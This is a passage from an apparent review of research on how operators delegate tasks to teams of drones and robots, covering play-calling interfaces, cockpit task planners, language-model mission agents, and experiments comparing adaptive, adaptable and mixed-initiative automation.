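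Operators could call the same plays by mouse, touchscreen or voice. In a trial of the later version, eight people made 388 play calls, three by voice and none by touch. A spoken command opened a play, but the vehicles had no order to carry out until the operator confirmed it. The two people who used voice did not confirm their plays straight away, and those calls took an average of about 14 minutes to complete.

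### Delegating by task from a cockpit

Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich designs systems for pilots who fly their own aircraft while directing several uncrewed ones. In the group's approach, called task-based guidance, the pilot assigns high-level tasks to software agents aboard the uncrewed aircraft, and the agents work out the steps.

In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte define a task by its action, target, success criteria and any constraints. For a reconnaissance task, the constraints might include the camera's angle to the ground. The success criteria tie the task to a result, whereas a plan in Miller's sense is not tied to one. The pilot may not have to state these criteria, because the action sometimes makes them obvious.

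After specifying the task, the pilot still has to assign it to an aircraft. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns*, let the pilot do this at four levels of detail:

- **Team:** the planner picks the aircraft and finds a place in the schedule. If the task needs several aircraft, it also divides up the work.
- **Vehicle:** the pilot picks the aircraft, and the planner finds the best place in its list of tasks.
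- **Position:** the pilot also decides which tasks come before and after.
- **Time:** the pilot sets the exact start, which the planner has to respect.

The pilot assigns tasks on a timeline with a row for each aircraft. If an aircraft lacks the right sensor for taking a photograph, its row has no slot for that task. If the pilot inserts the task between two of an aircraft's existing tasks, the planner adds the flying time and schedules the second task later. If another aircraft's attack depends on that second task, the planner delays the attack too. These changes appear as soon as the pilot makes the assignment, so the pilot can see its effect on the rest of the mission.

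The group chose a central planner after trying other arrangements. In one, the pilot gave a task to the whole team and the aircraft negotiated the details among themselves, which made the team harder for the pilot to follow and control. A central planner can still produce a schedule that is optimal by its own measure but not what the pilot meant. The pilot then picks up the task and assigns it again. If the model lacks a dependency between two tasks, the pilot has to notice that it is missing and add it by hand.

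Heilemann and colleagues tested this design with eight German Air Force pilots, who flew missions in a fast-jet simulator. When the pilots delegated to the team, the planner distributed 105 tasks, and the pilots moved 9 of them from their own jets to another aircraft. Three of the pilots did not want to do those tasks personally.

Assigning a task is only the beginning of supervising it. Dudek and Schulte list feedback for each stage:

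- While the pilot is specifying the task, the system should flag impossible settings and suggest alternatives.
- At assignment, it should point out conflicts with other tasks.
- Before execution, it should describe the steps that the aircraft is about to take.
- During execution, it should show the current action and the reasons for it, and report when the chances of success change.
- Afterwards, it should report success or failure and the resources used.

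In the earlier example of cloud drifting over a target, the operator lacked a report on the changing chances of success. Dudek and Schulte had implemented only part of this list when they wrote. Pilots could assign tasks by voice and touch, and the aircraft's behaviour was programmed in a form that could generate feedback on its actions and help with problems. They had not yet studied how different kinds of feedback affect the pilot.

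### Automation that proposes the plan

The planners described so far mostly complete what the operator has begun. In two recent designs for military cockpits, the automation proposes a whole plan and the pilot judges it.

*Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) describes a "Quick Tactics" menu that lets a helicopter pilot order a coordinated attack or reconnaissance. For an attack, the pilot selects the targets and can hold some drones in reserve. The system chooses the drones, divides the work and proposes a plan that the pilot can accept, decline or alter. It always leaves it to the pilot to confirm that each target is a threat and, afterwards, that the attack has destroyed it.

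The planner searches for the allocation *A* of a set of tasks *T* to a set of drones *U* that maximizes the probability of success, *P(A)*. For an attack, that probability depends on the chance that a weapon hits and the chance that a hit destroys the target. If no single drone's chance of destroying the target is above a set threshold, the planner may assign more than one.

One central agent can do the calculation, or the drones can hold an auction in which each bids its own chance of completing a subtask. A central agent uses the drones more efficiently, but it is less robust and may be too slow for a complex mission. An auction scales better, but its results may be worse. It may also provide no common measure of success to show the pilot, which would make the plan harder to judge. In 2025 this was still a concept, and implementation and tests by German Army pilots were planned.

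*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) focuses on how to present the proposals. In its example, a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway during a strike on an airfield. The automation proposes plans A and B, and the screen shows both beside the current plan, with the routes in different colours on one map. One plan might be more likely to succeed but lose more drones, and the pilot has to decide whether the better chance of success is worth the extra losses.

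Each plan has an overall success rate at the top. Below it are the plan's compliance with the mission's objectives and its risk, and below those are icons for issues such as timing or danger to the pilot's own aircraft. The icons are grey for no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Further detail, down to the state of an engine, appears only when the pilot asks for it.

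This display should make comparison quick, but the top figure needs careful reading. In one example, 60% compliance and 80% risk give an overall success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall rate as the sum of the two measures, but these figures don't add up to 40%, so the calculation must involve some further conversion or weighting. As with the policy scores, the weights determine how many lost drones a successful strike is worth. They developed the interface with fighter pilots, but a full evaluation by pilots was still the next step.

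### Instructions in ordinary language

Some new systems let the operator write an instruction instead of choosing from a library of plays. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator writes a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". An AI agent at the ground station plans the mission by writing code and assigns one agent per drone to verify possible incidents. The operator receives the locations of the incidents, with camera images as evidence. A study with one to five drones produced a simple formula for how long a mission will take, which helps the operator decide how many drones to send.

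Writing the sentence about the houses is much easier than building a play. But the sentence doesn't specify the steps or what counts as a finished search, so the agent has to decide both in its code. The operator can use the images to check the fires that the drones report, but not to find fires that they miss.

*UAVGENT* (2026) addresses what happens after the plan starts. Most systems that turn language into robot commands translate the instruction once, then run the result until it succeeds or fails. In UAVGENT, a language model supervises the task throughout and adapts it as conditions change, while conventional control software keeps the drones stable. This resembles the Playbook's event handler, except that the supervising software also interprets what the person wanted. The paper's claim that this keeps commands "always aligned with the user's intention" is too strong, because although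 software can check a route against the fuel supply, it has to infer the operator's intention from words alone.

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a system that keeps the person involved for longer. Its chat interface turns the pilot's request into a written flight plan, which the pilot can revise. Once satisfied, the pilot presses one button to generate a route, another to turn the route into a detailed path, and a third to upload the path to the drone's control system. The pilot can stop at any of these points. After the upload, the pilot supervises the flight through the control system instead of the chat.

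## Does flexible delegation improve performance, and what does it cost in workload?

The earliest experiments on delegation interfaces used RoboFlag, a computer simulation of capture the flag in which one person commands a team of robots against an opponent with a team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with the game. Miller was a co-author, so some of the people testing the idea had also proposed it. Participants used a simple form of Playbook. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, steer the robots by hand between waypoints, or do both.

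In the first experiment, the opponent sometimes attacked and sometimes defended, and participants could not predict which. They succeeded more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second experiment, people did best when they could freely mix plays and manual control, though they rated their workload slightly higher. Mixing the two is useful when, for example, an opponent slips past a robot told to patrol the border. The robot will keep patrolling, but the operator can take manual control and send it in pursuit.

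The third experiment varied two of Miller's dimensions, abstraction and aggregation (here, how many robots receive each order), to find out which kind of flexibility helps. Waypoints were the lowest level of abstraction. The middle level had three plays: circle defence, circle offence and patrol border. The highest level had "superplays" for offence, defence or a mixture. Each superplay combined several plays and needed more than one robot. The researchers tested eight interfaces.

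| The operator gives orders as | To one robot at a time | To the whole team | To as many robots as the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays | Tested | – | Tested |
| Superplays | – | Tested | Tested |
| Any of the three | – | – | Tested |

The four interfaces in the last column counted as flexible, and the bottom one was flexible in both respects. With four robots, people performed better on the flexible interfaces than on the restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots.

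*Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, a companion paper by co-author Furukawa, reports that participants also rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher on interfaces that offered only waypoints than on those that offered plays. Plays therefore saved effort, but the researchers hypothesized that, with eight robots, choosing among so many ways of giving an order cancelled out the saving.

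The experiment can't confirm this by itself. The two sides were always equal in number, so an operator with eight robots also faced eight opponents, which made the game harder in two ways. Eight robots may have overwhelmed everyone, which would make any difference between interfaces hard to detect.

### A simulated operator

Furukawa tried to test the hypothesis with a computer model of the operator. The model breaks the job into recognizing the state of the game, making a decision and carrying it out. Each step takes a random amount of time and makes demands on the operator's sight, hearing, thinking, movement and speech. The workload estimate is the sum of these demands over a minute of play.

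Two assumptions distinguish the interfaces. The first is that decisions take longer when there are more options, and the second is how likely the operator is to have to step in and correct the robots. For an operator who can select any number of robots, Furukawa set that chance at 0.2 with waypoints, 0.1 with plays and 0.05 with superplays, and doubled all three for a team of eight.

Furukawa ran the model a thousand times for each interface and team size. Simulated workload was higher with eight robots and was also high on the fully flexible interface, especially with eight robots, much as in the participants' own ratings. The model's estimates were far too low for the two interfaces that command the whole team at once. Furukawa had assumed that those interfaces needed fewer corrections, and the fit improved when he replaced their correction values with the ones for selectable groups.

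This is weaker support than it may appear. The model gives a flexible interface a high workload partly because Furukawa assumed that more options mean slower decisions, and he adjusted the correction rates after seeing the ratings. The very small p-value for the effect of team size adds no support, since running a simulation more times can shrink its p-value. The model shows that the effort of choosing could produce roughly the ratings that people gave, but not that it did. Because the model estimated only workload, it also could not show that this effort cancelled the gain in performance.

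### What an extra option costs

Delegating a task saves the work of doing it but adds work of other kinds. The operator has to choose what to hand over, give the instruction, check the result and sometimes correct it. Delegation saves time only if

*choosing + instructing + checking + (chance of a correction × time to correct) < doing the task by hand.*

An invented example shows how having another option can help or hurt. Suppose a task takes 40 seconds by hand, while instructing the automation with a play takes 5 seconds and checking takes 10. In half of the situations, the play fits well and has a 10% chance of needing a 50-second correction, which adds 5 seconds on average, for an average total of 20 seconds. In the other half, the play fits badly, the chance of a correction is 90%, and the average total is 60 seconds.

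| Interface | Play fits well | Play fits badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control only | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Plays only | 20 s | 60 s | 40 s |
| Free choice, 4 s to choose | 24 s | 44 s | 34 s |
| Free choice, 12 s to choose | 32 s | 52 s | 42 s |

An operator who chooses quickly and correctly between the two methods gets the advantages of both. If choosing takes 12 seconds, the operator would do better with either method alone, and wrong choices would lower performance further.

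The example also helps explain the RoboFlag result. Doubling the number of robots would double the number of orders, but by itself it would not change the fact that free choice takes less time per order than the alternatives. That advantage would vanish only if the operator chose more slowly or less well with more robots to consider, or fell so far behind that the interface no longer made a difference.

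Checking the automation is the easiest part of delegation to skip. Failing to give an instruction is obvious because nothing happens, but an operator who skips a check saves 10 seconds and usually sees no ill effect. Performance scores in a short experiment may therefore improve because people have stopped checking.

Parasuraman was cautious about the early results. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* calls the RoboFlag evidence preliminary and notes that the benefits might not hold under high workload and stress, which is a serious gap for a technology meant for combat. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), which Parasuraman also co-wrote, describes the concept as partially validated on a relatively simple task. It lists unbalanced workload and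 long switching times as possible drawbacks that needed realistic tests.

Freedy and colleagues proposed an interface for commanding two ground robots and a helicopter on a search for roadside bombs. The operator could leave planning, system monitoring and sensor data analysis to the automation, or open any of them and work through the details. Because so much information could overload the operator, they added an on-screen assistant that suggests the next action and draws attention to critical problems. The operator can turn it off. The assistant might help the operator choose faster, but the operator also has to judge its advice. The paper describes the design and a planned test scenario but reports no results.

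### Changing strategy in mid-game

Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) studied switching times in a further RoboFlag experiment that compared a flexible interface with fixed automation.

The idea of a switch cost comes from laboratory psychology. It is the difference between a person's response times just after changing to a different task and their response times while continuing the same task. In RoboFlag, the operator changes strategy, for example when they have been attacking and need to bring robots back to defend.

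The switch cost was smaller with the flexible interface. One likely reason is that an operator limited to plays must find one that serves the new strategy, even if none fits well, whereas an operator with free choice can start by moving a robot. Another is that people lose track of robots running on their own and must check where they are before redirecting them.

A delay of a few seconds can lose a flag, but the time taken to change strategy doesn't show how many more orders the operator will have to give. A robot sent to a waypoint needs another order once it arrives, whereas a play keeps it defending until further notice. An operator who takes longer to change strategy with a play may therefore be finished, while one who quickly sets a waypoint may have several more orders to give. The game also has clearly marked sides and few kinds of order, so the experiment is better evidence that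 flexibility makes switching easier than of how many seconds it would save a drone operator.

### Plays against other kinds of help

RoboFlag compared plays mainly with steering by hand. Designers also have cheaper options, such as automating a few steps of a procedure or improving the display. Lisa Fern and Robert Shively compared three levels of help in a 2009 study of drone supervision, *A comparison of varying levels of automation on the supervisory control of multiple UASs*. Their example of attacking a target shows how the levels differed:

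- **With tools,** the operator armed the laser, marked the target with it, sent the coordinates to an armed drone, switched to that drone, armed the missile and fired.
- **With scripts,** one command covered the work with the laser. The operator then switched drones, armed the weapon and fired.
- **With plays,** the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and fired.

Operators using plays responded fastest, rated their workload lowest, and did better on a secondary task. One would expect these gains when a single command replaces five steps and the play fits the job exactly. The result is weaker evidence about flexibility, since operators had few options to choose between.

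Fern and Shively later worked on a larger test in which two people shared a pool of drones. For *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) recruited six pairs of friends or co-workers. All 12 were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone or served in the military.

One member of each pair watched the exit of a building in a simulated city, and the other watched a suburban road. Between them they had three or five drones. Both could see every drone's camera picture, but only one person at a time could control a given drone, and the other had to request it. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and the participants had four jobs, in order of priority:

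1. **Attack high-value targets.** These were military vehicles on which a gun suddenly appeared. The operator had to confirm each one with a second drone's camera before firing.
2. **Track other military vehicles** until they stopped or acquired a gun.
3. **Mark civilian vehicles** as friendly.
4. **Answer chat messages** about the mission, such as how many drones the participant was controlling.

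Every pair worked in three modes. In the manual mode, they steered the drones and cameras themselves. The tools mode added three aids: lines showing where each camera was pointing or could point, a zoom that kept the same patch of ground in view, and a way to link cameras so they moved together. The plays mode offered one play that had drones watch a place, another that had them search along a route, and a third that locked the cameras on a target and put the laser and weapon on standby. In the third play, the operator still had to switch on the laser and fire.

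| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

The overall score weighted the jobs by importance and did not include speed. A correct attack earned 50 points, and firing on the wrong vehicle lost 100. Tracking a military vehicle earned 20, answering a message earned 10 and marking a civilian vehicle earned 5, with smaller deductions for misses.

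Plays clearly outperformed tools. They also scored 4.6 points higher overall than manual control, but that difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error, calculated from the published test statistics, is roughly 7 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for manual control to a 12-point advantage for plays. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not between pairs, and two people who share drones affect each other's scores.

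The poor result for tools suggests that help can fail when its use is unclear. The name of a play such as "Prosecute Target" makes it fairly clear when to use it, whereas an operator has to work out what linked cameras are good for. Fern and colleagues suspect that participants needed more practice to develop strategies for the tools. Participants' ratings only partly reflected the problem. On one scale, they rated tools and plays equally useful, at an average of 6.75 out of 7. At the end of the experiment, however, they rated the tools less useful than the plays for the mission, and many felt that the tools had made their attacks worse.

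### Workload that doesn't show in the ratings

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three modes, averaging near the midpoint of the NASA-TLX scale in each. If plays reduce the operator's work, this result needs explaining.

People may put the effort they save into other tasks. Fern and colleagues treat marking civilian vehicles as a kind of secondary task. Participants with plays marked about 8 percentage points more of these vehicles than participants with manual control, and they answered chat messages faster. Both results suggest spare capacity. If participants used that capacity on these tasks, a workload rating for the whole mission would not show it.

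However, participants answered fewer chat messages with plays (55%) than in manual mode (64%). The researchers suggest that manual control made people look over the whole screen, including the chat window, while plays and tools drew their attention towards the camera pictures. They call this narrowing of attention tunnelling and think it might lessen with experience.

It may also have been a reasonable way to score points. Each mission had six messages and 30 civilian vehicles. The lower response rate meant about 0.6 fewer messages answered per mission, worth at most 9 points including the deduction for a miss. The extra vehicles came to about 2.4 per mission, worth about 17 points. Participants could see the list of points throughout, so some may have decided to put off answering the chat.

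The experiment recorded only whether people replied, so it can't distinguish those who read a message and put it aside from those who never looked at the chat window. The difference matters a good deal for supervision, because an operator who never looks could miss an order to stop. The messages were also quiz questions that people could ignore without harm.

Pairs also scored higher with more drones, 62% with five compared with 55% with three, and their workload ratings did not rise significantly. Two people sharing five drones have a much lighter load than one RoboFlag operator with eight robots, which may be why the two results look like opposites. The mission also stayed the same size when the pairs got more drones, whereas the RoboFlag operator got more opponents. How many machines one person can supervise depends on team size and the demands of the task as well as on the interface.

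Fern and colleagues link the success of plays to how closely the three available ones matched the mission. A small set would be less useful where tasks change often, unless operators could easily modify the plays.

### What a dozen gamers can show

Twelve people are enough to reveal a large difference, such as the 19-point gap between plays and tools, especially when each person tries every interface, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out. A sample of 12 is much less useful for showing that two things are equal. The study found no significant difference in workload, but it could easily have missed a modest rise or fall.

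Small samples are even worse for measuring rare failures. If none of 12 participants makes a particular serious mistake, the share of people who would make it could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An experiment can therefore produce good average scores but almost no evidence about how often an operator fires on the wrong vehicle.

The choice of participants also affects the results. Laboratories often recruit university students or other young volunteers because they are easy to find and learn simulations quickly. Fern and colleagues required participants to play video games regularly because gamers tend to do well at such tasks. Their manual speed may have made manual control look better than it would with other operators, and their inexperience may have hurt their performance with the tools, which require some strategy. These young men also lacked a soldier's sense of what a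 wrong shot means, although the 100-point penalty was a sensible attempt to make wrong shots matter to them.

The comparisons between interfaces probably apply to real operators better than the scores or times do. These comparisons still need to be checked with people who know the job, as a few experiments have done.

### The same question for fighter pilots

Heilemann and colleagues tested eight German Air Force pilots who had between 480 and 3,500 flying hours. The pilots flew two missions in which they fitted each task into the drones' schedule themselves and two in which the planner helped. They were delegating in all four missions, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a planner to delegation. It did not compare delegation with flying the drones by hand.

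The planner saved an average of only 0.9 seconds per task. However, this average excludes delegations that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which occurred without the planner. These were largely for tasks on which other tasks depended, so the pilot had to rearrange the rest of the plan. The planner saved much more time on such tasks. A planner thus seems to help little when the task order is simple and a lot when one change affects several other tasks. The average also comes from about 400 delegations by only eight pilots, so it may be less precise than it appears.

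Mistakes were rare in both conditions, with three when the pilots planned alone and two when they used the planner. Pilots took about 180 seconds to find and correct a mistake on their own, but about 20 seconds with the planner, which pointed out the conflict. Five mistakes are too few for a statistical test, but the difference is large, and it concerns how long checking takes, which the robot and drone games did not measure. An interface can reduce the work of delegating by showing the operator where to look, as well as by shortening the instruction.

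When a situation called for several aircraft, pilots could hand one task to the whole team or assign each part separately. They gave it to the team 81% of the time, and this was 9.5 seconds faster on average. Some of that saving may reflect how pilots chose between the two methods, since they may have assigned the parts separately in awkward situations that would have taken longer anyway. Pilots who later moved a task to another aircraft also lost part of the time saved.

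For tasks that needed only one aircraft, the pilots usually did more of the work than they had to. Most often they chose both the aircraft and the task's position in that aircraft's schedule, although the planner could have chosen both. Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the pilots had spare capacity, since overloaded pilots would presumably have left more to the planner, but professional habit would explain it equally well. Some pilots nearly always set the position, while others mostly picked an aircraft and left the position to the planner, so a single fixed level of delegation would have suited some of them badly.

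Even with the planner, giving the order could take too long when a threat appeared suddenly. Heilemann and colleagues concluded that the automation might then have to help form the plan on its own initiative, because a pilot with only seconds to react has no time to decide how to delegate.

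## Who should decide when the automation takes over?

Adaptive automation, which steps in by itself, could help a pilot who has no time to delegate, but the pilot may not want the help or may not notice the change. Adaptable automation leaves the decision to the operator, and in a mixed-initiative arrangement either the operator or the automation may make it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes a mixed-initiative version in which the operator and the computer suggest changes and approve each other's suggestions.

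### The case for the operator

Operators who switch on the automation themselves know that it is on and which tasks they still have to do, but if it switches itself on, they have to notice. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* that changes in how automation behaves can upset the mental picture people have built of it. Automation can be as dangerous when it hands a task back as when it takes one over. Autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused aviation accidents, yet researchers have paid more attention to when automation should start helping than to when it should stop.

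Operators also tend to want control. In earlier studies by John Lee, Neville Moray and Victor Riley, people strongly preferred to do tasks by hand even when they could automate them. This is a reason to expect resistance to adaptive automation. It also suggests that operators who are free to choose will leave useful automation switched off.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested the argument about awareness with 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator did four cockpit-like tasks at once: answering radio calls, responding to warning lights, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated the workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce the workload most. In the "forced" condition, it took over that task,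 and the aviator could neither refuse nor take it back. In the "voluntary" condition, it turned a switch red to suggest automating the task, and the aviator decided whether to do so.

The experimenters paused the simulation periodically to ask questions. On questions about understanding the situation, aviators scored 0.20 higher with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these questions was which tasks the automation had handled in the previous round, and people remember a decision better when they make it themselves. The result therefore supports the claim that operators who decide on the handoffs know who is doing what, but it is weaker evidence that they understand everything else better. On questions about what was on the screen at that moment, aviators scored about 0.08 lower with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering the suggestions took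 some of their attention. Workload ratings hardly differed.

With voluntary handoffs, the aviators also spent about half as much of their viewing time on the fuel task while the automation handled it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. But they had set the automation to perform that task at about 80%, so looking away could also mean missing its mistakes. Some of their other conclusions need checking against their figures. For example, they credit a plainer display with better predictions of what would happen next, but they report average prediction scores of 0.29 with the plainer display and 0.63 with the fuller one.

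In the voluntary condition, the software monitored the workload and proposed each change, so operators were not solely in control. The experiment is therefore better evidence for having software suggest changes and operators decide than for relying on operators to delegate on their own initiative.

### When the operator has no time to ask

The main objection to adaptable automation is that it takes time and attention to use, and an operator may run out of both when help is most needed. Feigh and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people stopped planning ahead when they became very busy. In another, people under time pressure lost the benefit of a better task order because working it out took too long. As an extreme case, Feigh and colleagues give the example of a collision avoidance system that takes over the flying when it detects another aircraft so close that human reflexes may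 be too slow.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tried to measure the burden of requesting automation. Participants watched for failures in an automated system and managed a set of resources while a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, with 40 students, the brain signals of half the participants switched the tracking task without any deliberate choice on their part. Each of the others was paired with one of these participants and received the same schedule of switches, regardless of their own brain signals. In the second experiment, half of the participants pressed a button to automate the tracking for 10 seconds, and the others again received a partner's schedule.

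People with the button managed resources worse, and rated their workload higher, than people who got the same amount of automation at the same moments without asking. The difference presumably came from having to decide and press. However, the button was an unusually laborious way to delegate, because a minute of help took six presses, whereas a play can run until further notice.

In the first experiment, participants performed no better when their own brain signals timed the switches than when someone else's did. Awareness improved only among people whose attitudes made them prone to complacency (checking automation too little). When Bailey and colleagues directly compared the brain-based system with the button, the only significant difference was that people with the button rated their workload higher. Earlier studies of the same kind of brain-based system had found better tracking, so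 the evidence on performance is mixed.

### What tells the machine to step in

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule for when it should act. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists triggers based on events, operator performance, physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. Feigh and colleagues also include time and place.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
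|---|---|---|
| Event | An enemy radar detects the aircraft, so its defences switch on | Takes no account of how the operator is coping |
| Performance | The operator's tracking errors pass a limit | Help comes only after the work has suffered |
| Physiological signal | Brain activity, pupil size or heart rate suggests overload | Signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts overload from the tasks in progress | A person may cope better or worse than the model predicts |
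| Time or place | The aircraft is 10 miles from the start of its descent | Takes no account of unexpected events |

The brain-based system that Bailey and colleagues used shows how a physiological trigger works. Electrodes at four places on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and software measures how much of the signal's power lies in three frequency bands: beta, alpha and theta. It then calculates an engagement index:

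*engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta).*

If beta made up 20% of the power, and alpha and theta together made up 40%, the index would be 10. In practice it ranges from about 2 to 20, and higher values mean the person is more engaged. The software calculates the index over the last 20 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. When the index moves away from the person's normal level, the system switches the tracking task to keep engagement moderate. Averaging over 20 seconds smooths out some of the noise but also delays the response, so the index is better suited to an operator whose attention is drifting than to one who has just come under attack.

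Event triggers are simpler, and operators can learn them in advance. If the defences always switch on when an enemy radar detects the aircraft, the pilot is unlikely to be surprised. Designers have to foresee the event, though, and the same event may overwhelm one pilot and barely trouble another.

Automation can activate at the right moment and still give the wrong help. Feigh and colleagues describe a pilot with a failed engine who receives routine weather updates instead of a list of nearby landing sites. The right moment is also hard to judge. In one study they cite, software that predicted whether a person was free to be interrupted agreed with the person's own report only 78% of the time.

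### Two hundred searchers

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared all three arrangements in a simulated search for people lost in the wilderness. Each participant supervised 200 robots, which had ten minutes to find five missing people. Ten items from each person's backpack were scattered nearby, along with hundreds of unrelated objects. Whenever a robot found an object, the participant had to keep or reject it.

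The searchers could sweep an area quickly, spaced 30 metres apart, or search a small area closely, spaced 6 metres apart. The arrangements differed in who could direct them:

- **Adaptive:** the searchers chose their own areas. When the supervisor confirmed a backpack item, some of them began a close search around it. The supervisor could do nothing except classify items.
- **Adaptable:** the supervisor made every change. Searchers could have permission to choose their own areas, but those with an assigned area stopped when they finished it and waited for orders.
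- **Mixed initiative:** the searchers started on their own, and the supervisor could redirect them at any time. Once they had finished an assigned area, they chose the next one themselves. Either side could start a close search.

In the first experiment, 12 people each completed four searches. The arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of missing people found or in the estimated chance of success. They differed only on measures that Hardin and Goodrich had rated unimportant: how far the searchers travelled, how much ground they covered and how many objects the supervisor classified. Doubling the unrelated objects from 200 to 400 slowed classification but did not significantly affect the search for people.

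For the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of noticing an object, so a quick sweep detected only a quarter of the objects that searchers passed. These changes made good directions from a human more valuable but the simulation less realistic, because the original detection rates had come from search-and-rescue experts. The differences were much larger than in the first experiment.

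| Measure | Adaptive | Adaptable | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Tied for most | Tied for most |
| Estimated chance of success | Lowest | Middle | Highest, about 57% |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Time to classify an object | 163 steps | 923 steps | 550 steps |
| Supervisor's effort in directing searchers | None | Higher | Lower |

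The searchers covered the most ground under the adaptive arrangement but found the fewest people. Of the many objects they collected, 88% were unrelated to the missing people. Human supervisors covered less ground and concentrated on the promising parts.

Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative was best overall, though it only tied with adaptable control on the number of people found. It had a higher estimated chance of success, calculated from where the searchers went and how likely they were to notice someone there. But the reported test compares all three arrangements at once, so it doesn't show that this lead over adaptable control is reliable. The clearer advantage of mixed initiative over adaptable control was that supervisors spent less effort directing searchers and classified objects faster.

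Part of that advantage came from searchers carrying on without orders. Under the adaptable arrangement, supervisors had often not noticed when searchers finished, or had been too busy to respond. A better default, such as having searchers choose their own next area when they finish, might have removed much of the idle time without letting them overrule or interrupt the supervisor.

Supervisors were also better at some decisions than others. Some of them had a map of likely areas, which was right about four of the five missing people, but having it made little difference to the results. Hardin and Goodrich noticed that supervisors often sent searchers from far away when closer ones were free, and suspect that this cancelled out the benefit of knowing where to look. A planner that picked the nearest free searchers would have left the supervisor to make the more useful decision of where to search.

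### Sharing control without losing track

In a mixed-initiative design, either the operator or the automation can change who does what, so the operator may lose track of who is responsible for a task. The Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS), a mixed-initiative delegation interface for supervising several uncrewed vehicles, addresses this with a language for describing the human-machine team. Freedy and colleagues, some of whom went on to develop AIMS, had proposed a clearer split, in which the operator would allocate the automation and the interface would choose what information to show.

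*Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface* (de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) reports that operators who tried AIMS accurately remembered who was responsible for each role, and that their trust matched what the automation could do. These results suggest that shared control need not confuse people. However, the study assessed understanding and trust, and was not designed to show that AIMS outperforms an interface that only one side controls. In *Design and evaluation of the Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS)*, Jacobs, Chabuk and colleagues (2012) expected higher levels of assistance to let one operator control more while keeping workload manageable, but this was an analytical estimate.

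Automation can also adapt how it presents information without changing how the vehicles are controlled. Feigh and colleagues describe a communications aid that detects when soldiers have a high workload and stops sending them messages automatically. Instead, it sorts the messages by importance, and the soldiers retrieve them when they have time. The soldiers keep control of the main task, but the aid has to recognize urgent messages.

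### A meta-analysis to treat with caution

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, should help settle the dispute. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies comparing adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35, safety and the handling of failures by 0.30, and trust by 0.40, and it reduced workload by 0.50.

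These figures are too unreliable to build on. The margins of error for performance, safety and workload are all exactly ±0.25, which would be a remarkable coincidence for three outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways. Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies disagreed but doesn't report them, and doesn't list the 35 studies. Two of the studies cited for the effect on workload are missing from the references. Several links in the reference list carry a tag that ChatGPT adds, so ChatGPT probably supplied at least some of the references. Other researchers can't check the conclusions, though none of this proves them wrong.

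Even without its flaws, Johnson's analysis would not show who should decide. Its pooled figures compare flexible automation with fixed automation or none, and Johnson counted systems as adaptive even when the user makes the change. Johnson also ranks the operator's state as the most effective trigger and performance as the least, but gives no figures for the ranking.

Johnson summarizes two experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues that address this question more directly. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and felt more confident than people with adaptive automation. People sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when poor performance triggered the change in automation than when an event triggered it or they made the change themselves. Johnson attributes this to people feeling corrected when a machine takes over just as they falter. In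 calmer conditions, no arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

### Do people know when to delegate?

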